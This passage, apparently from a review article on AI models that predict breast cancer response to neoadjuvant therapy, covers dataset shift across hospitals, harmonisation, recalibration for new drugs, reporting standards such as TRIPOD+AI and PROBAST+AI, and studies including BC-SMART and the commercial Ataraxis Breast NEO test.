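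The shared model may also fail at hospitals outside the federation. *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis* warns of serious drops in performance on images from hospitals that did not take part in training, because a network can learn the peculiarities of the participating hospitals' equipment.

### Why accuracy changes in a new hospital

Dataset shift in pCR prediction has four main sources, which affect a model in different ways.

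| What differs | Typical effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Scanners, scan settings, tissue staining | The inputs change, so the model ranks patients less well and its AUC falls |
| Patient mix | The AUC can rise or fall even if every patient's probability is right |
| Definition of pCR | Probabilities are too high or too low, and some correct predictions count as errors |
| Drug regimen | Probabilities are too high or too low, and the ranking may change too |

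Laboratories cut tissue to slightly different thicknesses and use dyes of different strengths, and each make of slide scanner records colour differently. Pathologists learn to ignore the resulting differences in colour, but a network may not. MRI scans also vary with magnet strength, contrast timing and the manufacturer's software, and the MAMA-MIA entries had to handle all of these at once. In their review, *Artificial intelligence for triple-negative breast cancer from imaging to multi-omics*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count such differences among the main weaknesses of the evidence, along with inconsistent definitions of the outcome.

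Hospitals can also define a model's inputs differently. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating MRI radiomics and deep learning for predicting pathologic complete response*, trained a model on 404 patients at one Chinese centre and tested it on 174 at another and on 284 from Duke University's public MRI collection. At the Chinese centres, the "HER2-positive" subtype included every patient with a HER2-positive tumour. At Duke it included only 27 of 74, apparently because the team had grouped those whose tumours also had hormone receptors with the HR-positive, HER2-negative patients. The team's clinical model, which used subtype as one of its three inputs, had an AUC of 0.716 at the second Chinese centre and 0.591 at Duke. The difference in how subtype was defined may account for part of the drop.

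### Testing with one hospital left out

When developers have data from several hospitals, they can estimate how a model will do in a new one by leaving each hospital out in turn. With the four French hospitals, they would train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat this until each had been the test hospital once. Granzier and colleagues did the same with their two Dutch hospitals. A federation can do this without moving any records, because the server can leave one hospital out of training and then send that hospital the finished model to test.

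A random split of pooled patients is a much easier test. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients and have pCR rates of 45% and 25%. A network that learns only to recognise the first hospital's staining, and gives all of that hospital's patients the higher probability, will have an AUC of 0.61 in a random split without learning anything about tumours. Its AUC should drop to about 0.5 on patients from a third hospital.

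The results from the separate hospitals are more useful than their average. An AUC of 0.75 everywhere is more reassuring than 0.90 in three hospitals and 0.55 in the fourth, because the next hospital may resemble the fourth. However, developers test a slightly different model on each left-out hospital and usually train the final model on all the hospitals, so the final model still needs an external test. If they try many designs and keep the one with the best left-out results, those results are no longer a fair test. And if all the hospitals follow the same imaging protocol, the results show little about how the model would perform at a hospital with a different protocol.

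Wei, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Value and Cross-Center Validation of Pretreatment Tri-Modal Ultrasound Deep Learning*, trained a model at one hospital and tested it at two others, without rotating the hospitals' roles. The study covered 1,089 patients across the three hospitals, all in the Chinese city of Lanzhou. The model uses three kinds of pretreatment ultrasound: greyscale images, colour images of blood flow, and images taken after an injected contrast agent has reached the smallest vessels. A network analyses the tumour and a 10 mm rim around it in each kind of image, and the model then adds the usual clinical and biopsy data. The team fixed the model and its cutoff before testing at the other two hospitals.

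| | Training hospital, held-back patients | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 246 | 160 | 111 |
| pCR rate (breast only) | 36.2% | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| Stage T3 tumours | 15.4% | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| AUC, clinical data only | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.798 |
| AUC, ultrasound and clinical data | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| Calibration slope, clinical data only | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
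| Calibration slope, ultrasound and clinical data | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The other 572 patients at the first hospital formed the training set. A calibration slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out as widely as they should be. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

These are excellent results, and the full model barely lost accuracy outside the training hospital. At the locked cutoff, it predicted pCR for about 102 of the 271 outside patients, and about 79 of them had it, a PPV of 77.5%. The other 23 still had invasive cancer in the breast. The team defined pCR by the breast alone, a definition the FDA rejects, so some of the 79 may still have had cancer in the lymph nodes.

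The hospitals were also quite similar, which made the test easier. They are in the same city, followed common imaging rules and had nearly the same pCR rates, so good calibration was easier to achieve than it would be in a hospital where 20% or 60% of patients respond. The team included only patients with complete records, all three kinds of ultrasound and images clear enough to analyse, and excluded women with several tumours in the breast. The model doesn't take the drug regimen into account. Its ultrasound part alone had AUCs above 0.90 in every subgroup, including the molecular subtypes. Clinical equations reach only about 0.65 in triple-negative cancer, and the best MRI entry in MAMA-MIA reached 0.57 across all subtypes. Another team needs to confirm such a large advantage in another region before anyone relies on it.

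### Making scans from different hospitals comparable

Developers can also try to remove the differences between hospitals, a step called harmonisation. The most common method for image measurements is ComBat. Suppose a texture measurement averages 10 in hospital A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 14 in hospital B, with a standard deviation of 4. In its simplest form, harmonisation puts the measurements from both hospitals on a common scale, say with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. A tumour that measured 12 in A and one that measured 18 in B were each one standard deviation above their hospital's average, so both become 15. ComBat also makes the estimates for small hospitals more stable by combining information from many measurements, and it can preserve differences due to factors the developer lists, such as subtype.

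Harmonisation can erase real differences. If hospital B's tumours have higher texture values because it treats more advanced cancers, the method will remove part of the information the model needs. If the developer prevents this by listing pCR among the factors to preserve, the test patients' outcomes will influence their measurements, and the test will overestimate the model's performance. The method also requires scans from a group of patients at the new hospital, so a doctor can't apply it to the first patient there. The hospital would first have to collect scans, calculate its adjustment and lock it along with the model.

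Wei, Shu and colleagues applied ComBat to the radiomic measurements from all three of their patient groups, including the Duke patients who were supposed to be the external test. Before the adjustment, the measurements formed three separate clusters, one per group. Afterwards the clusters largely overlapped. The final model, which also uses a neural network and clinical data, had an AUC of 0.916 at the second Chinese centre and 0.83 at Duke. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the algorithm, out of six, that had the highest AUC in those same two groups. Duke's pCR rate was 23%, compared with 37% at the Chinese centres.

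Some developers build the adjustment into training. *ClinRAG-GRAPH* (2026) describes a model for MRI, clinical and biopsy data that uses domain adversarial learning. One part of the network is trained to predict which hospital a scan came from, while the rest is trained to make that prediction fail. Like ComBat, this risks removing useful information, because features that reveal the hospital may also help to predict response when the hospitals' patients differ.

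A different approach is to measure how fast contrast agent leaks from the blood into the tumour. Unlike brightness, this rate is a physical quantity, so it should not depend on the scanner. *Prediction of Early Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Response of Breast Cancer* (2025) used a neural network to estimate such rates from ordinary clinical scans taken early in treatment. The study analysed 1,073 patients from four public datasets and predicted pCR by logistic regression on the rate maps, the tumour's shape and clinical data.

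| Test set | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| A2, from the same study as the training patients | 0.82 (0.72–0.91) |
| B | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| C | 0.77 (0.66–0.86) |

On the combined external datasets, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a reference method (p = 0.003). In test set A2, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.80). That makes sense if the rates mainly remove differences between scanners, which matter less within one study. The gain is modest, though. Subtype alone gives an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 in mixed groups, not far below 0.75, and this model had clinical data and scans taken after treatment had begun. The scans date from 2002 to 2016, before immunotherapy became part of treatment for triple-negative cancer.

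### Correcting a model when the drugs change

Harmonisation can't correct for a new drug, because the scan or slide from before treatment looks the same whichever drug follows. Developers can often correct the predicted probabilities instead (recalibration).

In the first analysis of KEYNOTE-522, 51.2% of patients reached pCR on chemotherapy alone and 64.8% with pembrolizumab added. The odds of pCR are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it. They were 0.512/0.488, or 1.05, without pembrolizumab and 0.648/0.352, or 1.84, with it, so the drug raised them about 1.75 times. If a model fitted to patients on chemotherapy alone gives a probability $p$, the corrected probability is

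$$p' = \frac{1.75\,p}{1 - p + 1.75\,p}$$

A prediction of 50% from the old model should therefore become about 64%, 20% should become 30%, and 80% should become 88%. In a logistic regression, the correction adds 0.56, the natural logarithm of 1.75, to the constant. It doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same.

The correction assumes that pembrolizumab multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. This may well be false, since the drug works through the immune system and could help some tumours much more than others. Suppose the old model gives two women 40% and 60%, and the drug triples the first woman's odds but does nothing for the second. Their true chances are then 67% and 60%, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. Adjusting the constant cannot change that order, so the developers would have to retrain the model on patients who received the drug.

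The factor of 1.75 is also a group average, and it is too small for individual patients if their chances of response vary widely. Suppose the old model gives half of the patients 35% and the other half 65% (an AUC of 0.65, about what clinical equations achieve in triple-negative cancer). To raise the average from 50% to 64%, every patient's odds must rise about 1.85 times, so a prediction of 50% should become 65%. If the model instead gives half of the patients 20% and half 80% (an AUC of 0.80), the factor is about 2.35, and a prediction of 50% should become 70%. The factor of 1.75 is therefore accurate enough for a weak model but not for a strong one.

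The trial result is also uncertain. KEYNOTE-522's later analysis, which included more of its patients, found a smaller gap, 63.0% against 55.6%. With those figures the odds rise only 1.36 times, and the 50% becomes 58%. Instead of relying on the trial, a hospital can compare predictions with outcomes in its own patients on the new regimen, and it should keep doing so after it adopts a model. This takes time, however. If 64 of the first 100 patients reach pCR, the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 73%, a range wider than the effect of pembrolizumab in the trial.

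Researchers at Centre Léon Bérard in Lyon are collecting data on the new regimen, chemotherapy with pembrolizumab. According to Unicancer's *Mes données de santé*, a French register of research on patient data, the hospital plans to test whether MRI before treatment can predict response in about 150 triple-negative patients who received this regimen. The hospital also supplied data from 99 patients for the federated slide model, which predicts response to chemotherapy.

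Newer HER2 drugs raise the same problem. In the trial behind the May 2026 approval of trastuzumab deruxtecan before surgery, the pCR rate was 67.3% with the new regimen and 56.3% with the older one. The odds of pCR were therefore about 1.6 times as high, so a patient with a 50% chance according to a model of the older regimen should have about a 62% chance with the new one. This assumes an equal benefit for everyone, which is doubtful here as well. Trastuzumab deruxtecan uses HER2 to carry chemotherapy into the cell, so the amount of HER2 on a tumour may matter differently than it did with earlier drugs. *Beyond pCR Prediction* mentions an ultrasound model for patients whose tumours have low levels of HER2, but those patients received conventional chemotherapy. None of the studies in the review predicts response to trastuzumab deruxtecan given before surgery.

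## How far the published studies can be trusted

Published results on pretreatment images vary widely. In Lanzhou, ultrasound combined with clinical data gave AUCs above 0.9 at hospitals whose data had not been used to train the model, while no MRI entry in the MAMA-MIA challenge scored above 0.572. Differences in the images and patients must explain some of that gap, but some may come from how researchers build and test their models. Carlini, Foca and colleagues (2026) make it possible to examine this in *Artificial intelligence for predicting pathological complete response to neoadjuvant therapy*, which gathers the AI studies of a single subtype, triple-negative cancer. A better predictor would be especially welcome for this subtype, because routine clinical data give an AUC of only about 0.65.

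### Fifty-eight studies of one subtype

Carlini and colleagues searched three databases up to 1 January 2026 and kept 58 studies, all from 2018 or later. Every study defined pCR as no invasive cancer in either the breast or the lymph nodes, so differing definitions can't explain the differences in accuracy. MRI was the most common data type (26 studies). Logistic regression was the most common method, and only 12 studies used deep learning.

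| Feature of the 58 studies | Result |
|---|---|
| Used existing records only | 52 (90%) |
| Wholly or partly prospective | 6 (10%) |
| Tested the model on an independent group | 22 (38%) |
| Median training group | 74.5 patients |
| Median internal validation group | 48 patients |
| Median external validation group | 64 patients |

The pooled AUC was 0.79 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.83), well above that of the clinical equations. Carlini and colleagues pooled internal validation results because studies reported them most consistently, so the figure describes how the models did on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. It also rests on only 19 of the 58 studies. Of the rest, 23 reported too little to calculate the uncertainty of the AUC, and 16 validated their models on fewer than 30 patients.

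The results of the 19 studies also varied more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation beyond chance, was 73%. Based on the reported spread, the true AUC of another model of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.90. Leaving out one study, by Zhao and colleagues, cut I² to 46%. It is probably the American registry study, whose AUC in triple-negative cancer was 0.654. If so, the study with the most patients had an AUC far below the average.

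Carlini and colleagues compared groups of models to find out what the better ones had in common.

| Models compared | Pooled AUCs | p |
|---|---|---|
| One type of data / several types | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Without / with radiomics | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Data from before treatment only / also from during treatment | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Without / with clinical data | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.54 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and no single feature accounted for more than about 11% of the variation. Models with clinical data did slightly worse, although such data should help or at least do no harm. Comparisons between studies are weak evidence here because the studies differ in their patients, hospitals and drugs as well as their models.

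Carlini and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. If researchers published every result, the results of small studies would scatter evenly above and below the average, but in this set the scatter was lopsided (p = 0.029). They point out that the test is unreliable with so few and such varied studies. Still, the bias could easily arise. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.65 and a team tests it on 48 patients (the median in this set), 19 of whom have pCR. About one such test in 20 will give an AUC of 0.79 or more by chance, and a team that gets 0.62 may be less likely to submit a paper than one that gets 0.79.

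The reviewers judged the risk of bias with PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction studies. Most of the problems were in the statistical analysis, because samples were small and few teams had tested their models elsewhere. It was also doubtful whether most of the models could be used in ordinary clinics, mainly because they needed complicated inputs such as radiomics and gene data. Only two of the 58 studies included patients treated with pembrolizumab, and 15 did not report the drug regimen. The average AUC in new hospitals with current drugs is therefore probably below 0.79, but these studies are not enough to calculate how far below.

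### Ways to overstate a model's accuracy

Radiomics makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. *A multimodal deep learning radiomics nomogram integrating clinicopathological features* (Qi, October 2026), a study of triple-negative cancer, computed 1,409 measurements for each of several image types. Suppose a team makes 1,409 measurements on 75 patients, 30 of whom reach pCR, and none of the measurements is related to response. About 70 of them will still pass the usual significance test (p < 0.05). The best one will have an AUC of about 0.74 in those patients, and the sum of the ten best will reach about 0.95. In new patients, the AUC of that sum will be 0.5. Real radiomic measurements overlap a great deal, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it is the main reason training results mean so little.

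Held-back patients give a fair test of a model only if the team chose its measurements without them. If the team uses all the patients to pick the ten best measurements and then splits the patients into training and test groups, the test patients have already influenced the model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) calls this data leakage. The split looks proper in the published paper, so a reader can detect the leak only if the paper describes the order of the steps precisely.

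Qi seems to have avoided this problem, since feature selection and tuning used only the 268 training patients, and the locked model was applied once to 82 patients from two other hospitals. The AUC was 0.917 in training, 0.883 in held-back patients from the same hospital and 0.856 in the outside group, where a model using only clinical and pathology data reached 0.721. This pattern is believable and suggests that scans can add predictive information in triple-negative cancer. However, the 95% interval for the outside result runs from 0.773 to 0.921, and the patients were treated between 2018 and 2023.

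A team can also choose the cutoff after seeing the test results. If a model gives each of 48 test patients a random number, and the researchers try every possible cutoff and report the best result, its balanced accuracy will average nearly 0.6 instead of 0.5, which is higher than any MAMA-MIA team achieved. Qi fixed the main cutoff on the training patients, and at that cutoff 26 of the 35 outside patients with a positive prediction had pCR, a PPV of 74%. The paper also reports a PPV of 85% at a stricter cutoff of 0.65, but that figure comes from comparing several cutoffs and needs to be confirmed in new patients.

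Exclusions are harder to spot because they happen before the analysis starts. *Evaluating the Predictive Value of Post-Treatment Superb Microvascular Imaging for Complete Response* covers an ultrasound test rather than an AI model, but it has the same problem. The study began with 162 women and excluded 47. Seven of those had responded completely, leaving no tumour site that ultrasound could find, and eight others developed metastases during chemotherapy and never had surgery. Excluding some of the best and worst responders can raise the reported accuracy, but it can also lower it, since a tumour that has vanished from the scan is easy to classify. The published PPV therefore doesn't apply to every patient seen in the clinic.

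Prospective studies also lose patients. *Development and validation of an MRI spatiotemporal interaction model* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that compares an MRI scan from before treatment with one taken after one or two cycles. The researchers recruited 78 patients for a prospective test and reported results for 64, of whom the model classified 56 correctly (88%). If it had been wrong about all 14 missing patients, its accuracy would have been 72%. This worst case is unlikely, but readers can calculate it only because the paper gives both the number recruited and the number analysed.

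Some exclusions make a study's data more uniform but the resulting model less relevant. In *A computer vision method to evaluate tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes*, a Canadian team studied patients treated between 2009 and 2021 but excluded those with triple-negative cancer who had received pembrolizumab, because there were too few of them. Doctors would now mostly use such a model on patients like those excluded.

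### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

Readers can check for most of these problems only if researchers describe what they did. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items that every paper on a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model is a simple equation or a neural network. For a pCR model, these items matter most:

| TRIPOD+AI item | What a pCR study would have to report |
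|---|---|
| Treatments | The regimens in the training and test groups, including immunotherapy and HER2 drugs |
| Outcome | Which definition of pCR the pathologists used, and whether they knew the model's predictions |
| Sample size | Why the number of patients was enough, separately for training and testing |
| Missing data | How many patients lacked a scan, slide or receptor result, and what the team did about it |
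| Cutoff | How the team chose it |
| Patient flow | How many patients entered and remained at each stage, with and without pCR |
| Full model | A formula, code or program that lets others test it |
| Performance | Results with uncertainty ranges, including key subgroups, which for pCR should mean the subtypes |

TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a study can comply with it by stating that it tested its model on 40 patients, even though that is too few. Collins and colleagues avoid the word "validation" for such tests because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A good result in one hospital, with one set of drugs, is evidence of how the model performs in that setting.

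Moons and colleagues designed PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging study quality, to replace the 2019 version that Carlini and colleagues used. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, each set covering patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. In *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, reviewers applied the tool in another field. Among other things, they checked whether each predictor would be available when doctors needed the prediction, and under analysis they looked at sample size, missing data, leakage and overfitting. A pCR model for choosing the first drugs would fail the availability check if it needed a scan from the third week of treatment, although it could be suitable for deciding whether to stop early.

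The ratings are strict. In *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, which also applied the tool, a high risk of bias in one domain was enough to make the overall rating high. Most pCR studies would probably be rated high on sample size alone. The overall rating therefore doesn't separate a study with one weakness from one with six, so readers need the ratings for each domain. A high risk of bias doesn't prove that a result is wrong, and Moons and colleagues note that bias can make a model look worse or better than it is.

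### How many patients an external test needs

Statisticians long used a rule of thumb that an external test should include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Under current guidance, researchers decide how precise the performance estimate must be and calculate the sample size from that. The table shows this calculation for a model with a true AUC of 0.79 in a subtype where 40% of patients reach pCR, roughly the rate in triple-negative cancer.

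| Patients in the test | Likely range of the measured AUC | Likely range of the measured pCR rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (the median in the 58 studies) | 0.67–0.91 | 29%–52% |
| 100 | 0.70–0.88 | 31%–50% |
| 200 | 0.72–0.86 | 33%–47% |
| 350 | 0.74–0.84 | 35%–45% |
| 1,000 | 0.76–0.82 | 37%–43% |

A test on 64 patients can barely distinguish a model that would be a real advance from an ordinary clinical equation. Small tests also make calibration hard to judge. If a model predicts an average chance of response of 40% and 41% of patients in a small test respond, the true rate at that hospital could still be ten percentage points higher or lower. Qi reports a calibration slope of 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but a test on 82 patients could easily have missed a serious error.

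Testing a model separately in each subtype takes many more patients. About 10% of patients with HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer reach pCR, so a test with 100 responders needs about 1,000 such patients. The number needed also depends on the decision the model will guide. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of patients with a positive prediction still have cancer, researchers need about 60 positive predictions, all correct, and more if any are wrong. Few published models have had a test that large.

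Small studies have kept appearing since Carlini and colleagues finished their search. *Prediction of pathological complete response after neoadjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model that reads the text of biopsy reports, based on 171 patients at one Chinese hospital, 64 of whom had pCR. Another model, *BCMM*, combines MRI with clinical data and had a cross-validated AUC of 0.795 in patients from the I-SPY 1 trial. Its developers write that this result doesn't establish clinical usefulness and that the model still needs an independent test. Such studies can suggest ideas worth pursuing, but their AUCs aren't reliable estimates of accuracy in practice.

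### BC-SMART: scans, slides and clinical data together

*BC-SMART* (Tang, Weng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that does better on several of these points. It uses only information available before treatment. One network processes the contrast MRI slice by slice and learns how much weight to give each slice. Another processes the biopsy slide in tiles, as the French federated model does, and learns which tiles matter. Each network produces a score, and a logistic regression combines the two scores with routine clinical and pathology data. This last step is the same kind of equation as the German clinical model, with two more terms, and a doctor can see how much each term contributed.

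The researchers divided 705 women from four institutions into training, internal test and external test groups. The combined model, BC-SMART, had an AUC of 0.903 in the internal test and 0.901 in the external one, and it did better than versions that used only clinical data, only MRI or only slides. The same lead researchers had earlier obtained external AUCs of 0.89 to 0.92 with the two-scan MRI model. Surprisingly, BC-SMART does as well without a scan taken during treatment. Either the slides make up for the missing scan, or the two groups of patients differ in how easy their responses are to predict.

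Collins and colleagues include a separate checklist for abstracts, which covers the number of patients who had the outcome and uncertainty ranges around the results. The BC-SMART abstract gives neither of these, nor the size of the external group, the calibration or the results within subtypes. The size of the external group matters less than usual here. If it had 60 patients, 30% of them with pCR, the AUC could plausibly be anywhere above 0.80. With 200 patients, the range would be about 0.85 to 0.96. Even 0.80 is higher than the AUC of every clinical equation in the earlier tests, so sampling error is not the main worry.

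Calibration is more doubtful. Accuracy fell from 87.2% in the internal test to 82.9% in the external test, although the AUC hardly changed. Poor calibration at the new hospital is a common cause of this pattern, because the old cutoff is then no longer appropriate. Chance or a different pCR rate could also explain the drop, and a calibration plot would help identify the cause.

In the German clinical group, 40% of the pairs of one responder and one non-responder had the same subtype. If BC-SMART's patients were similar, the model would need an average AUC of at least 0.75 within subtypes to reach 0.90 overall, even if it ranked every pair of different subtypes correctly. Recognising triple-negative tumours therefore could not explain its overall AUC alone. But an average of 0.75 could still include a weak result in one subtype, such as the German equation had in triple-negative cancer.

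Tang and colleagues also produced heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the score. The marked areas lay in the tumour, around it and along its border, where a pathologist or radiologist would look. This makes it less likely that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the scan. But the model could still be responding to image texture produced by the scanner inside the tumour, because the heatmap would look the same.

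### Doctors with the model's help

The researchers then ran a reader study, in which doctors judge past cases whose outcomes the organisers already know. Junior and senior multidisciplinary teams used BC-SMART through a prototype web page, and both groups predicted pCR more accurately and more confidently with its help than without. This suggests that the doctors neither ignored the model nor misread its output, which an AUC can't show. The earlier MRI paper compared a model with doctors, whereas this study tested them together, as they would work in practice.

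Doctors' average accuracy can improve even when a model leads them into new mistakes. Suppose the doctors alone are right in 70 of 100 cases and the model is right in 83, which is about the accuracy of BC-SMART in the external test. Suppose also that the doctors alone were right in 10 of the 17 cases the model gets wrong. If they adopt the model's answer every time, they will be right in 83 cases. The reader study would show a gain of 13, made up of 23 corrected mistakes and 10 new ones. The doctors would also be more confident about those 10, so a rise in confidence is good only if it occurs mostly in cases they get right.

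Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, affects experienced doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These figures can't be transferred directly to pCR, because the researchers planted the wrong suggestions and rating a mammogram is a different task. The problem could well be worse for pCR, because a radiologist can look at a mammogram again, but a doctor has very little to check when a model predicts how a tumour will respond in five months.

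A reader study can measure how often doctors follow the model's wrong predictions if its organisers report those cases separately and each team commits to its own answer before it sees the model's. The doctors' PPV will look much better than it would in practice if half of the test cases have pCR when only a quarter of patients in the clinic do. No patient's treatment depends on the answers in a reader study, so a doctor may accept a 75% chance of pCR on a web page and still hesitate to give a real patient less chemotherapy because of it.

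### What a trial in live use would add

Collins and colleagues list separate reporting standards for the stages after a reader study. DECIDE-AI covers small, early evaluations in which doctors use the system on current patients while researchers watch for safety and usability problems. CONSORT-AI covers the clinical trials that may follow. For BC-SMART, an early evaluation would show how many women have a usable MRI scan and a usable slide in time for the treatment decision, how often the advice changes the plan, and what happens when a team disagrees with it.

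A randomised trial would show whether patients benefit from the model's advice, but it could easily be too small. Suppose the advice changes the drugs for one patient in five and raises those patients' chance of pCR from 30% to 45%, a large effect. The pCR rate across all patients would rise by only three points, say from 40% to 43%. A trial comparing teams with and without the model would need about 4,200 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If researchers instead ran the model on everyone and randomised only the patients whose treatment its advice would change, they would need about 160 in each arm, but would have to run the model on about 1,600 patients to find them.

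## A commercial test that reads the biopsy slide: Ataraxis Breast NEO

BC-SMART is still a research prototype, but doctors can already order a test that makes the same kind of prediction. Ataraxis AI, a company in New York, launched Ataraxis Breast NEO on 9 April 2026. The doctor orders it after the first biopsy, before choosing a treatment. The company combines a digital image of the biopsy slide with routine clinical data and returns the patient's chance of pCR, whatever the cancer's subtype.

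Ataraxis sells NEO as a laboratory-developed test, a test that one laboratory both designs and runs. That laboratory has a certificate under CLIA, the US quality rules for clinical laboratories. According to the launch announcement, Ataraxis developed NEO on data from over 1,000 patients and validated it on data from over 1,500. The announcement includes no AUC, PPV or other measure of accuracy.

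Detailed results came six months later, in a preprint by Park, Biswas and colleagues (2026), *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies*. Twelve of its 25 authors own shares in the company.

### From a stained slide to gene activity

A biopsy slide shows how densely the tumour cells are packed, how many are dividing and whether immune cells have moved in. NEO uses these features in two stages. A network first estimates how active the tumour's genes are from the slide, and a much smaller model then predicts pCR from those estimates and the clinical data.

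They split the problem because they had only 1,080 patients with a known response to use for development, and each supplied a single label. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumours, pairs slides with measured gene activity, so each patient supplies thousands of measurements. The team used 8,742 of these patients, with 32 types of cancer, to build the first network, called MORPHEUS. It works in four steps.

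1. Software cuts the tissue on the slide into squares about a tenth of a millimetre wide. A typical slide yields about 4,100.
2. A network called Falcon turns each square into a list of up to 1,536 numbers that describe its appearance. Ataraxis trained Falcon on about two billion squares without any medical labels, using altered copies of the same tissue much as pimed-lab did in the MAMA-MIA challenge.
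3. MORPHEUS gives each square a weight and takes the weighted average of the descriptions.
4. From that average, it estimates the activity of 14,773 genes.

The third step is

$$Z = \sum_j a_j h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the description of square $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. MORPHEUS first gives every square a relevance score. If three squares score 2, 0 and 0, it takes the exponentials (7.39, 1 and 1) and divides each by their sum, which gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The first square therefore dominates the average. In the early version of the French federated model, every square counted equally, so a small but telling area could disappear among thousands of uninformative ones.

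Park and colleagues compared the estimates with measured gene activity in 1,473 patients from a second collection. The correlation for a typical gene was only 0.20, so the estimate accounted for about 4% of the variation between patients. For the 1,000 best-estimated genes in each type of cancer, it was 0.52, or about a quarter of the variation. MORPHEUS did best with genes linked to immune cells and connective tissue and, in many cancers, genes linked to cell division, all of which change how tissue looks. Two breast pathologists checked some of the results by eye. They found blood vessels in squares with high estimates for blood-vessel genes and none in squares with low estimates.

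### From gene activity to a probability

These estimates are too noisy to be of much use one gene at a time, so the team combines 2,427 genes into five scores, each a weighted sum, which cancels out many of the errors. The choice of genes hardly matters. With 25 random lists of 1,000 genes and no clinical data, the AUC ranged from 0.679 to 0.699, compared with 0.689 for all 14,773 genes. The slide probably reflects, in broad terms, how fast the tumour is growing and how active the immune system is, and almost any long list of genes captures this.

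The second stage adds eight clinical items to the five scores: age, tumour stage, lymph-node stage, whether the cancer is ductal, whether it is lobular, and whether it is positive for oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors and HER2. Two kinds of model use these inputs. One fits a separate curve to each input and adds up the results, which shows how much each input contributes. The other is a small neural network. The team split the training patients into three groups, held back each group in turn, and adjusted the probabilities to fit the held-back group. NEO's final prediction is the average of 12, one for each combination of the two versions of Falcon, the two kinds of model and the three held-back groups. In the curve-based model, the clinical items shifted the prediction more than the slide did (by an average of 0.44 against 0.28 on the log-odds scale).

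### Results in nine groups of patients

The team tested NEO on 1,412 patients from nine other groups in five countries, with 51 to 391 patients in each group. The team counted pCR only if the breast and lymph nodes were both free of invasive cancer, and 37% of the patients reached it. The table compares NEO's results with those of the American clinical equation that Zhao and colleagues built from registry data.

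| Patients | NEO, AUC (95% interval) | American clinical equation, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.792 (0.732–0.852) | 0.781 |
| HR-positive, HER2-negative | 0.762 (0.686–0.837) | 0.811 |
| Triple-negative | 0.699 (0.643–0.755) | 0.654 |
| HER2-positive | 0.669 (0.576–0.763) | 0.744 if HR-positive, 0.616 if HR-negative |

The columns cover different patients, and the equation had an easier test than NEO because its test patients came from the same registry as its training patients. Still, NEO has no clear overall advantage over the equation, which needs no slide. NEO's most useful result may be in triple-negative cancer, where clinical data predict response poorly.

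NEO's AUC ranged from 0.658 to 0.880 across the nine groups, a far wider spread than chance would explain. Much of the variation probably reflects the mix of subtypes. One group, from Dordrecht in the Netherlands, had only triple-negative patients, so telling subtypes apart could not raise NEO's AUC there. Within triple-negative cancer, results varied between groups no more than chance would explain. Given the overall spread, the AUC at a new hospital could plausibly be from about 0.63 to 0.95.

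Park and colleagues also measured how much the slide adds to clinical data in the same patients. The neural-network part of NEO had an AUC of 0.746 with clinical data alone and 0.785 with the slide as well. Pooling the within-group differences gave a gain of 0.028 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.047). The intermediate gene-activity step seems to matter, because a network that predicted response directly from the slide, with the same clinical data, reached only 0.740.

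The baseline model in this comparison used limited clinical data, though. It recorded each receptor only as positive or negative and left out grade and Ki-67. In the German study, percentages for these markers raised the AUC by 0.022, almost as much as the slide added here. Some of what NEO extracts from the slide may therefore already be in the pathologist's report. In a further analysis that did include grade, a rise of ten percentage points in NEO's prediction was associated with 1.46 times the odds of pCR (95% interval 1.12 to 1.89). Grade therefore doesn't account for the whole gain, but the percentages still might.

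Two other comparisons give NEO an advantage, because it uses each patient's subtype while each alternative is a single marker. In 237 patients its AUC was 0.868, against 0.648 for Ki-67, and it easily outperformed four automated counts of immune cells, whose AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.58.

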